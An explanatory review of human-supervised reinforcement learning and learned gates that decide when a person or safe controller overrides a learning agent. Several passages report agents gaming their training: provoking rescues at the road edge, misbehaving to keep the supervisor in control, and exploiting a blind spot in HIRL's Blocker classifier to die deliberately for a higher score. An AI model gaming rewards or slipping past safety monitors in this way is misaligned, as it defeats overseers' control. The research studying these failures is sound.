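# Reducing human supervision effort in reinforcement learning through learned gating

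## Supervising an agent while it learns: the basic setting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Researchers have used it to train agents to play video games, drive simulated cars and control robot arms. An agent makes many mistakes while it learns, and where mistakes have serious consequences, the usual safeguard is a person who watches throughout training and takes over when something goes wrong. Several research groups have built learned gates, which are models that decide moment by moment whether the agent keeps control or something else takes over, so that the person doesn't have to watch all the time.

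### Learning by trial and error

An agent acts in a sequence of steps. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, and the surroundings move to a new state. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms to assemble computer parts and furniture. The state consists of camera images and readings of the arm's position, the action is a commanded movement of the arm, and the reward is positive when an image classifier recognises a finished task and zero otherwise. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) used MetaDrive, a driving simulator used throughout this literature. The state includes the simulated car's speed, heading and route, and 240 distance readings of nearby vehicles. Agents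 trained by ordinary reinforcement learning received rewards for progress and speed, plus 20 points on arrival.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so as to increase the return, a sum of all later rewards in which distant ones count for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the 20 points for arriving count as about 12 when the car is 50 steps from its destination.

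A value function estimates the return in advance. In the standard definitions, which Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, set out, Q(s, a) is the return to expect after action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions that the policy would choose in s. If Q is higher for braking than for accelerating, a policy that follows Q brakes. Many algorithms learn Q by repeated correction, moving the estimate Q(s, a) after each step towards

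r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′.

Under this rule, knowledge of a success spreads backwards from the end of an attempt to the steps that led there. An agent that never succeeds has nothing to spread, which is one reason learning starts slowly. An agent also needs more experience as the number of possible states and actions and the length of the task grow, and Luo and colleagues note that beyond some point this makes training on a real robot impractical. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that each real attempt uses time, equipment, energy and often a person's effort to supervise or reset the robot, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

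Early training is unsafe for model-free agents, which learn from outcomes without building a model to predict them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that, without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the result. In three Atari games where the researchers had labelled certain events catastrophic, agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes per game. Training in simulation first would avoid some of the danger, but for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Copying human demonstrations gives a safer start, though later reinforcement learning can bring dangerous behaviour back.

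Li and colleagues measured how human supervision affects an agent's safety and performance in a driving simulator. Two standard algorithms, each running for a million steps, caused about 2,770 and 24,340 safety violations. Three algorithms with built-in safety constraints caused between 1,840 and 11,640. When a person sat at the wheel, ready to take over, the agent trained for only 30,000 steps and caused about 30 violations. It then completed 83% of its test drives alone, compared with 82% for the best unsupervised agent.

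Much of that safety gain comes from the shorter training. The supervised car had about one violation per thousand steps, compared with 1.8 for the safest unsupervised car, although the supervised figure covers only early training, when an agent drives worst. Supervision took about 50 minutes of one person's attention, and the person overrode the agent on 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. That effort is bearable for an hour in a simulator, but not for the 100 million steps that Saunders and colleagues give as an example of training nobody could feasibly watch.

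### The gate and the behaviour policy

An intervention is any moment at which something other than the learning agent decides the action. The gate is the rule that decides whether an intervention takes place. It is a function g with two possible outputs: 0 leaves the agent in control, and 1 hands control to the override. The override may be a person, a fixed safe action or a separate controller. Agent and override together make up the behaviour policy, the mixture that acts in the environment during training. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, write it for a gate that calls a person, but the same formula holds for any override:

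behaviour(a | s) = (1 − g(s)) · agent(a | s) + g(s) · override(a | s)

Here agent(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy picks action a in state s. Since g is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero, so only one party has control at a time.

Suppose a simulated car approaches a traffic cone in its lane, and each step lasts one second. Each action is a pair of numbers. The first is steering, from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left), and the second is acceleration, from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle).

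| Step | Situation | Agent proposes | g | Override chooses | Car executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cone 25 m ahead | (0.0, 0.2) | 0 | – | (0.0, 0.2) |
| 2 | Cone 15 m ahead | (0.0, 0.5) | 1 | (0.4, −0.6) | (0.4, −0.6) |
| 3 | Cone 6 m ahead, car moving left | (−0.5, 0.3) | 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| 4 | Cone behind the car | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0 | – | (−0.2, 0.3) |

At step 2 the agent would accelerate into the cone, so the gate fires and the override brakes and steers left. At step 3 the agent would turn back too early, so the override keeps control. By step 4 the agent's proposal is harmless, and the car follows it again. A training record can keep both the proposed and the executed action, as Peng and colleagues do, but not the result of a proposal the car never carried out. An algorithm that learns from next states therefore has no next state for the acceleration proposed at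 step 2.

In this example the gate reacts to the proposed action as well as to the state, so strictly it is g(s, a). The formula then needs a small change, which Li and colleagues give:

behaviour(a | s) = (1 − g(s, a)) · agent(a | s) + G(s) · override(a | s)

G(s) is the probability that the agent picks an action the gate rejects in state s. Suppose that at step 2 the agent goes straight with probability 0.8 and steers left with probability 0.2. If the gate rejects only going straight, G is 0.8. The override replaces the agent's action 80% of the time, and the agent's own left turn goes through the other 20%.

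The mixture can perform well even when the agent alone performs badly. Li and colleagues normally penalise their agent for causing interventions. In a single run without this penalty, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, where the person always rescued it, and it completed none of its test drives alone. Researchers therefore have to test the finished agent with the gate and override switched off.

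A gate also needs a rule for ending an intervention. The person can decide when to stop, or the intervention can last a set number of steps. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses separate functions to start and end interventions. While the person acts, the system compares the person's action with the one the agent would have taken and returns control once the two are close enough.

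### Who decides, who acts, and when the gate learns

Human-in-the-loop systems differ in who decides when to intervene, who acts during the intervention, and when the gate is trained. The literature often conflates these three questions, although answering one does not answer the others.

Cai and colleagues distinguish human-gated methods, in which a person watches and decides when to intervene, from robot-gated (more generally, agent-gated) methods, in which a model decides. HIL-SERL, the system Luo and colleagues built for their robot arms, is human-gated. Its weakness is that the person must stay vigilant. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) calls this a "human bottleneck" because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely a robot can train.

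People also make mistakes about when to intervene and what action to take. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. Judged by a reference value function, their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections. A gate that copies human decisions about when to intervene can therefore repeat their timing mistakes, and even a well-timed request for help can lead to a poor correction.

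A model can decide when to intervene and still need a person to do it. AIM (Cai and colleagues) and AGSA (Xue and colleagues) both call an expert when the gate fires, so the person no longer has to watch for trouble but does have to be available. In HIRL (Saunders and colleagues), a classifier eventually substitutes a safe action by itself. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a recovery policy, a controller meant to bring the robot back from a bad state, and keeps a person in reserve for unsafe or unfamiliar situations.

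When the gate is trained matters because the agent changes as it learns. A gate can learn from recorded data before the agent's main training and then stay frozen, it can start with a short warm-up and keep updating, or it can learn throughout the agent's training. Researchers can examine a frozen gate before they rely on it, but Saunders and colleagues warned that the situations a gate must judge shift as the agent learns. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds that the right amount of help also shifts, because early interventions prevent repeated failures, while later ones can deprive the agent of practice in acting alone. A gate that keeps learning can follow these changes, but it may learn the wrong thing from new data.

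| Method | Who decides when to intervene | Who acts | When the gate learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues | A person | The person | No learned gate |
| HIRL, Saunders and colleagues | A person at first, then a classifier | The person at first, then a safe action that the classifier supplies | After the person's shift, then frozen |
| AIM, Cai and colleagues | An expert in the first one or two runs, then a model | An expert | Short warm-up, then continual updates |
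| AGSA, Xue and colleagues | A model | A person, for a set number of steps | Throughout |
| UniIntervene, Deng and colleagues | A model, with a person in reserve | A recovery policy, or the person in leftover cases | Before the agent's online training, then frozen |

Few learned gates get all their training offline. HIRL and UniIntervene are the clear cases, though HIRL's agent had already played for 4.5 hours under human supervision when the game was paused and the classifier learned from the supervisor's decisions. The agent then trained for another 12 to 24 hours with the classifier frozen. Lin and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one that built UniIntervene, confirm that its learned values and supporting modules are fixed before online learning begins. AIM resembles an offline method only in its warm-up.

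AIM also differs somewhat from the other four because its agent imitates the expert's actions and receives no reward. In its experiments, trained neural networks replaced human experts, so the results are evidence about how well a gate chooses when to request help, and much less about how people cope with the requests.

### Human effort, usability and task performance

Comparing these methods requires looking at human effort, the time and work that training takes from people. The simplest measure is the human intervention rate, the share of training steps during which a person controls the agent, but it leaves out time spent only watching. When Deng and colleagues ran HIL-SERL, the operator controlled the arm for 34% of the steps, although the method requires someone to supervise all of them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also points out that takeovers can become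 rarer while demonstrations, labels, audits and approvals take up more time.

Usability concerns how much concentration the work demands of the operator and how stressful it is. Task performance is what the trained agent achieves alone, most often measured as the share of test attempts in which it succeeds. These goals can conflict. Gao and colleagues observe that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding necessary help puts safety or the task at risk.

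The evidence on the three is uneven. Xue and colleagues covered all of them in one driving experiment. They counted the steps that involved a person, asked participants to rate their concentration and anxiety from 1 to 5, and tested the agent on unfamiliar roads. Deng and colleagues used success and intervention rates as their main measures and reported no survey of operators. Cai and colleagues had no human operators to survey.

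## Methods in which a person watches throughout training

In human-gated training, each takeover produces a record of the state, the action the agent proposed, the action the person took instead and the state that followed. Researchers have used this record as a training signal in several ways, each of which relies on a different assumption about the person. Imitating the corrections makes sense only if the person acts well, while penalising the agent for causing a takeover requires only that the person steps in at the right moments.

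### Imitating the corrections

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator did in each recorded state. Small errors carry the agent into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger ones. An older algorithm, DAgger, lets the partly trained agent act and collects the expert's preferred action in the states it reaches. At each step, the machine carries out either the agent's action or the expert's, chosen at random with weighted odds. This works badly with people because a steering wheel that responds to the driver only some of the time seems to lag, and drivers change their behaviour in response.

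Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave the person uninterrupted control instead. The gate is the person's own judgement of whether the state x belongs to P, the set of states that the person considers safe:

g(x) = 1 if x is outside P, and 0 otherwise

The person keeps control until handing it back, and only the steps under the person's control, where g(x) = 1, are added to the training data. After each round, the agent's network learns by ordinary supervised learning to reproduce the human actions collected so far.

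In the test task, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started with a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions, then went through five more rounds that each added about 2,000 human actions. On a real car driving among simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that the real car produced too little data for statistical conclusions, but HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

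The same work contains an early component of learned gates, a threshold on the agent's doubt. The agent was an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, and the spread of their outputs measured its doubt. The system logged the doubt at each takeover and set the threshold at the mean of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold collided about 12 times as often as cars that started below it. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and left an automatic gate for future work. They also note that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks in which a person cannot spot and react to danger quickly.

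### Raising the value of human actions

HG-DAgger ignores the actions that the person rejected. HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), the method behind the supervised driving experiment of Li and colleagues, uses them. The agent receives no reward from the simulator. It learns a substitute value function Q by minimising

I · [Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human action)] + [Q(s, executed action) − y]²

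where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The first term raises the value of what the person did and lowers the value of what the agent proposed. The second carries these values to other steps, including those the agent handled alone. Its target y is the discounted value of the next state, with a bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied.

An agent that maximised only this Q could learn to provoke rescues, as happened in the run without a penalty. HACO therefore charges a cost at the first step of each takeover:

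cost = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the human action)

The cost is 0 when the two actions point the same way and 2 when they are opposite. In the traffic cone example, the agent proposed (0.0, 0.5) and the person chose (0.4, −0.6), so the cost is 1.83. A second value function estimates the total future cost, and the policy maximises the first value function minus the second.

The graded cost accounts for slow human reactions. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its own mistake, and a flat penalty of 1 would punish that correction. In tests by Li and colleagues, a flat penalty gave worse results.

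PVP (Proxy Value Propagation), from Peng and colleagues, an overlapping team, replaces the open-ended comparison with fixed targets:

I · { [Q(s, human action) − 1]² + [Q(s, agent's action) + 1]² } + [Q(s, executed action) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)]²

HACO's first term keeps falling as the gap between the two values widens, whereas PVP's reaches its minimum when they are +1 and −1. When the researchers used HACO's term in PVP, success in the driving simulator CARLA fell from 73% to 27%. Without PVP's last term, success in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%, because the person's preferences no longer spread to states without takeovers.

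Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler method, giving the agent a reward of +1 whenever the person acted, but the agent learned to misbehave constantly to keep the person in control. PVP draws half of each training batch from human steps and half from the agent's own, because takeovers become rare as the agent improves. Without this balance, the agent sometimes forgot brief manoeuvres, such as accelerating from a standstill, that the person had shown it several times.

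In a MetaDrive comparison using a keyboard, the person controlled the car for 37% of the steps under PVP, 48% under HACO and 76% under HG-DAgger. The trained agents completed 86%, 14% and 5% of their test drives, respectively. HACO's 14% is far below the 83% that Li and colleagues reported for it when the person used a steering wheel. Because human time was scarce, Peng and colleagues ran the other methods fewer times than PVP and give no spread for their results, so the size of PVP's lead is uncertain.

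### Penalising what led to the takeover

All three methods treat the person's action as the right one. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, drop this assumption, on the grounds that noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it well. Consider a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that imitates this learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to stay out of such situations. RLIF's reward rule uses only the timing:

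reward = −1 for the last action before a takeover, and 0 for every other action

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the return by making takeovers as few and as late as possible. Value estimates spread backwards, so earlier actions that lead to a takeover also get lower values. With γ = 0.99, an action that is certain to lead to a penalty 50 steps later has a value of about −0.6.

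The penalty falls on an action the agent carried out. In the cone example, that is the gentle acceleration at step 1, not the rejected proposal at step 2.

RLIF needs the person's decision to step in to go together with poor behaviour by the agent. In simulation, the researchers modelled such a person with a reference value function, Q_ref. The simulated supervisor takes over with a probability of about 0.95 whenever

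Q_ref(s, supervisor's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

where a small δ represents a supervisor who objects to minor faults. On simulated control tasks, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, and the gap grew when the supervisor's own actions were poor. The researchers also trained a real robot on an insertion task with a human supervisor.

### Adding corrections to ordinary reinforcement learning

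HIL-SERL rewards the agent for finishing the task and uses human corrections to help it do so. Luo and colleagues prepare each task in two steps. An operator first guides the arm to collect about 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. These examples are used to train the classifier that supplies the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 full demonstrations. After this preparation, the robot practises while the person corrects it with a 3D mouse.

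The learner is off-policy, which means that it can learn from actions its own policy did not choose. It keeps past steps in two stores known as replay buffers. Demonstrations go into the first buffer, the agent's own steps go into the second, and human corrections go into both. Every training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, so the agent sees corrections more often than their number alone would imply. The loss for the value function is the standard one:

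[Q(s, a) − (r + γ · Q(s′, a′))]²

where r is the reward and the agent's current policy supplies a′. Nothing in this formula marks an action as human. A correction gains value only if it leads to reward, so the agent can abandon a clumsy human movement once it finds a better one.

Luo and colleagues report 100% success on every task, with 100 trials per task except for the assembly of a whole IKEA shelf, which had 10. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours, except for the timing belt, which took 6. An imitation learner trained with HG-DAgger had the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections.

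| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 100% | 29% |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 h | 100% | 79% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 100% | 26% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel, two arms | 2 h | 100% | 41% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 100% | 79% |
| Fit a timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 100% | 2% |

The live corrections mattered for tasks that need precision. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never fitted the dashboard panel, but it flipped an object in a pan every time. For one well-known result, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the researchers judged live correction impractical and used 30 demonstrations instead, so that result provides no evidence about supervision.

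Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested harder cases in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*. They allowed objects to move by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and left the arm free to rotate. After about an hour of training, HIL-SERL could not hang a decorative knot on a hook in any of 15 trials.

How a person corrects the robot also affects the result. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly guiding the robot all the way to success, especially early on, because this makes the value function too optimistic and training unstable. They found that specific corrections, with free exploration in between, worked better.

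| Method | What the takeover at the cone becomes | Task reward | Requirement on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | An example to imitate: (0.4, −0.6) in this state | No | Good actions |
| HACO | A higher value for (0.4, −0.6), a lower one for (0.0, 0.5), and a cost of 1.83 | No | Good actions |
| PVP | A target value of +1 for (0.4, −0.6) and −1 for (0.0, 0.5) | No | Good actions |
| RLIF | A reward of −1 for the agent's action at step 1 | No | Good timing |
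| HIL-SERL | A step stored in both buffers, with the usual task reward | Yes | Actions that help the agent reach the reward |

### Takeovers become rarer, but watching does not

When these methods work, the person takes over less often. HACO and RLIF penalise takeovers directly, and the others reduce them by making the agent more competent. In the last round of HG-DAgger's driving experiment, the person supplied fewer than the planned 2,000 actions because the car avoided trouble by itself. In the HIL-SERL runs, the intervention rate fell to zero by the end of training, and individual corrections became shorter.

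Watching time stays the same because the person is the gate. They have to evaluate g at every step, and deciding to leave the agent alone also takes attention. In the MetaDrive experiment with PVP, the person drove for 14,600 of the 40,000 steps and watched the other 25,400. One limitation Peng and colleagues list is that their method assumes a person is available and attentive throughout training.

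The learning rules depend on the person's attention. RLIF gives a reward of 0 to any action that nobody interrupts, and PVP treats uninterrupted steps as agreeing with the person's preferences. If the person looks away, the learner cannot distinguish inattention from approval. This risk probably grows late in training, when the person has least to do. Yet Peng and colleagues argue that the few takeovers that remain then are especially informative, because they show the agent how to behave in critical situations.

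Newer methods of this kind try to learn more from each correction, but they still need a person to watch. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations and relies on a person with a 3D mouse. Its evaluation covers five tasks on a real robot arm and measures success, human intervention and efficiency of execution.

### When people step in

A learned gate could replace the person watching if it could predict when that person would have intervened. Most research has assumed a rule for when people intervene. In RLIF, for example, the simulated supervisor compares the agent's current action with a better one and reacts to the difference. *Q-OIL* tested this assumption on recordings of its eight supervisors. Their 24 HIL-SERL runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 transitions, and about 40,000 of the transitions were human corrections.

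To judge these decisions, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, together with its value functions Q\* and V\*. The only reward comes at the end of a task, so V\* is higher the closer the robot is to finishing. The value of the robot's action, relative to the best one, was nearly the same in states where people intervened as in states where they did not. The difference was that V\* had typically levelled off or dropped over the period before a takeover.

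The resulting model of human intervention looks back k steps:

probability of a takeover at step t = α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

The fitted values are a window of nine steps, a δ of −0.158, an α of about 0.60 and a β of about 0.38. Because δ is negative, the fitted model counts a clear loss of value over the window as a stall, but not a plateau.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from a different picture of the supervisor. In their model, people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

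probability of a takeover = Φ( Q(s, human action) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − c )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, so the formula is a probit model. The expectation is taken over the person's mental model of the robot, since people usually have to decide before they see the robot's next action. The constant c is the effort of intervening. If the human action is worth 2 more than the expected robot action, the takeover probability is 84% for c = 1 and 16% for c = 3. The model fits the intuition that people step in sooner when a robot reaches towards a glass jar than a plastic one, because the bad outcome would be worse.

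MILE's formula is differentiable, so the robot can learn from the steps at which the person chose not to intervene. In a study with ten participants and a real robot arm, the model predicted takeovers better than either a plain neural network or always guessing that nobody would intervene.

The two models make different predictions about a robot that hovers beside a hole without inserting the peg. Each small movement may be almost as good as the best one, so the probit model predicts no takeover however long the hovering lasts, even though a person watching loses patience. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model accounts for only the current state and doesn't capture how people wait to see whether a robot will recover, although the network's input includes the three previous steps.

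In *Q-OIL*'s test on held-out data, the progress model predicted human takeovers better than the two alternatives, but still poorly. Of the takeovers it predicted, 17.5% were real, and it caught 61% of those that happened. The model based on single actions scored 11.4% and 45%, and random guessing at the human rate scored 8.4% on both measures. The test did not include MILE's model. Participants first learned an intervention protocol, then stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress, so the protocol may have directed their attention to progress and shaped the result.

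The tasks were also harmless, so this study cannot show how a supervisor guarding against a crash behaves. Such a supervisor has good reason to react to a single action.

### How good the corrections are

In the same recordings, *Q-OIL* found that only 52 to 70% of people's corrections beat the robot's own action. Converting values into time, it also found that the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish after a correction as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations by people. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

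These scores depend on the reference policy, which does the task in one good way. Someone who grasps an object from the left scores badly if the reference policy grasps from the right, even if both ways work. The researchers found that people's corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, so some of the apparent error is a difference in method. These differences still harm an imitating agent, because they give it contradictory examples.

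Zhao and colleagues saw the effect on real robots. While learning to hang the knot, an agent trained with HG-DAgger improved quickly at first and then dropped to 40% success as poor corrections accumulated. Their own method, SiLRI, estimates how much to trust the person in each state. It fits a model to all the human actions collected so far, which gives an average human action and a spread σ(s) for every state. The policy then minimises

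[ −Q(s, a) + λ(s) · d² ] / (1 + λ(s))

where d is the distance between the agent's action a and the average human action. The weight λ(s) grows while d² exceeds 6σ(s) + 0.1 and shrinks once it falls below. If people act consistently in a state, the limit is tight and the agent has to imitate them. If their actions vary, as they tend to in steps that need precision, the limit is loose and the agent follows the reward.

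SiLRI reached a stable 100% success rate on the knot after 60 minutes. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, one skilled and one unskilled operator each trained an agent. SiLRI held a success rate of about 74% across the two operators, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% and its lower bound fell to 40%. With one run per operator, this comparison is only suggestive. The later conference version of *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* covers nine tasks and reports that SiLRI learned at least 50% faster than HIL-SERL.

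SiLRI measures trust by the consistency of operators' actions rather than their quality. If operators make the same mistake every time, σ is small and the agent has to copy the mistake until the weight decreases.

*Q-OIL*'s own learning method treats corrections as hints about where to explore, adding a small bonus to the reward for human actions. Unlike the similar scheme that taught PVP's early agent to misbehave, it keeps two value functions. The first learns from the task reward alone. The second includes the bonus and guides the policy, but uses the first function's estimate of the next state's value. The bonus therefore raises the value of the human action without raising the value of the mistake that prompted it. On a task in which two robot arms put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the method succeeded in 50% of trials and a comparison method in none. The person controlled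 the robot for 18% of the steps, compared with 25% for the other method.

### Consequences for learned gates

A simple way to train a gate is to label each recorded step 1 if the person took over and 0 if not, then fit a classifier. The evidence on human timing suggests that this can go wrong in several ways.

The labels come late. If people wait for a stall of around nine steps before helping, the steps during the stall are labeled 0, although help would have saved the most time then. A gate that reproduces these labels will also wait. HG-DAgger's doubt threshold has the same problem because it is an average of the doubt at the moments people intervened, which may be some time after the trouble began.

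A gate also needs past states as input. A robot that has just reached a position and one that has been stuck there for ten steps may be in the same state but have opposite labels, and no function of the current state alone can label both correctly.

The labels are also noisy and rare. On the held-out data in *Q-OIL*, a gate that never fired would have been correct about 92% of the time, so accuracy is a misleading measure. The researchers therefore tuned their model on a score that combines missed takeovers with false alarms.

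The labels may also reflect the researchers' instructions more than the robot's situation. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent intervention slowed learning, and wrote rules for their operators. Under these rules, after three to five fully guided attempts, the operator lets the robot continue after a serious error until time runs out, and steps in earlier only if the same error happens again at the same place. This is sensible for teaching a robot, but a gate trained on the resulting record would learn that many serious errors need no intervention.

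Simulated supervisors avoid the cost of recruiting people, but they can lead researchers to choose the wrong method. In *Q-OIL*, four people supervised six learning algorithms on two tasks, with two runs per person for each algorithm. The researchers then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. With the progress-based supervisor, the six algorithms ranked in the same order as with real users. Results with the supervisor that reacts to single actions favoured HG-DAgger and placed HIL-SERL too low, while random interventions made HIL-SERL look too good.

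RLIF clearly beat DAgger's variants when the supervisor was simulated. With real people and a budget of 8,000 to 12,000 steps, RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed to learn, while HG-DAgger made some progress. The short budget explains part of this, since HIL-SERL does succeed with longer training. But a simulated supervisor that notices each bad action immediately also gives RLIF a cleaner signal than people do. A gate trained or tested with such a supervisor would have the same advantage, but would lose it with a real operator.

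## A classifier that takes over the job of blocking dangerous actions

The timing problems in human intervention records matter less when the gate only has to block dangerous actions. The human supervisor then just decides whether each proposed action is unacceptable, whereas someone helping a stalled robot has to judge when help is worthwhile. HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), the 2017 scheme that began the line of offline-trained gates, trains its classifier on decisions about whether actions are unacceptable.

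Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) had already described the blocking step in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with lava pits to reach a goal worth 1 point, and it loses 200 points if it steps into lava. When the agent tries to enter a pit, the overseer cancels the move, leaves the agent where it is and penalizes it at least 200 points. The scheme treats the agent as a black box, so it works with any learning algorithm. Overseeing the agent would have been far too much work for a person, so the researchers wrote a program to do it.

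They also worked out how accurate an overseer needs to be. Suppose the overseer's estimates of action values, Q_H, are wrong by at most β, and the overseer blocks every action for which

Q_H(s, a) < max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

The rule always allows the best action, because errors can push its estimate at most 2β below the highest one. Any other action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best, because the rule accepts a gap of 2β between the estimates and errors can add another 2β to the true gap. In the lava grid, an overseer with β = 10 would block every step into a pit. A classifier trained on human decisions has no such guaranteed limit on its errors, so its reliability has to be tested experimentally.

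### How HIRL trains the gate

In the first phase, a human overseer watches a new agent for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so they can keep up. At each step, the overseer sees the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the normal reward. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one the overseer would never accept, even at the start of training. For example, someone teaching a learner driver might tolerate them driving too slowly, but not hitting a pedestrian.

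In each Atari game, one kind of event counted as a catastrophe. Two of the researchers acted as the overseers.

| Game | Event to prevent | Replacement for a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | "Up" |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1, usually by touching the Coyote | The agent chooses again |

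A player can avoid all these events at the last moment. The researchers deliberately left out events such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The overseer therefore only had to notice when one of the chosen events was about to happen, and needed no skill at the game.

Every step in this phase produces a training example that consists of the state s, the proposed action a and a label y, which is 1 if the person blocked the action and 0 if not. In the second phase, a neural network called the Blocker learns from these examples. It takes the game image and the proposed action as input and produces a score B(s, a) between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for a classifier:

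−[ y · log B(s, a) + (1 − y) · log(1 − B(s, a)) ]

For a catastrophic action, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The gate then compares the score with a threshold τ:

g(s, a) = 1 if B(s, a) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, so the threshold τ should be low. Suppose that most catastrophic actions in the data score above 0.9 but one scores only 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 would let that one through, while a threshold of 0.05 would block it, along with every safe action that scores above 0.05. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent is free enough to learn the task.

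In the third phase, the Blocker works alone for 12 to 24 hours while the game runs at full speed. It still penalises blocked actions, but it chooses replacement actions more simply than a person does. In Pong and Space Invaders, it follows the fixed rules in the table. In Road Runner, the agent takes the penalty and chooses again until an action passes. The action with the lowest score always passes, so the agent always has at least one action available.

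### Results in the three games

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and learned to play well. They also improved faster than agents that received only penalties, even though blocking changes how the game responds to the agent and could have made learning harder.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. It reduced the death rate on Level 1 from one death every 200 frames without oversight to one every 10,000, but the aim was to have no deaths.

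Part of the difficulty is that an agent can raise its score by dying. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so an agent scores more if it dies at the right moment on Level 1 and repeats part of that level. Agents without oversight are known to learn this. The Blocker was supposed to prevent it, and an early version seemed to work, with few deaths for most of the training run. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight.

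Videos showed that the agent had found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker probably missed the danger because this position looks different from the rest of the level. An even earlier version of the Blocker had failed in other positions.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had trained the Blocker on and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After they retrained it, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few mistakes by a tired or distracted overseer can make a gate much weaker, and correcting them can take very little time. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, the researchers cleaned the labels partly by looking at frames where the Blocker's output differed from the person's decision.

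Accuracy on held-out data would not have revealed the problem, because that data comes from the agent's early play, when it had no reason to visit the corner. An agent explores partly at random, and when a catastrophe that the classifier misses brings extra reward, reinforcement learning makes the agent repeat it. Exploiting a rare classifier error can then become the agent's main strategy. This can happen even if the agent has no representation of the Blocker, as long as it has enough time and the forbidden event is rewarded.

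### Why the penalty alone did not work

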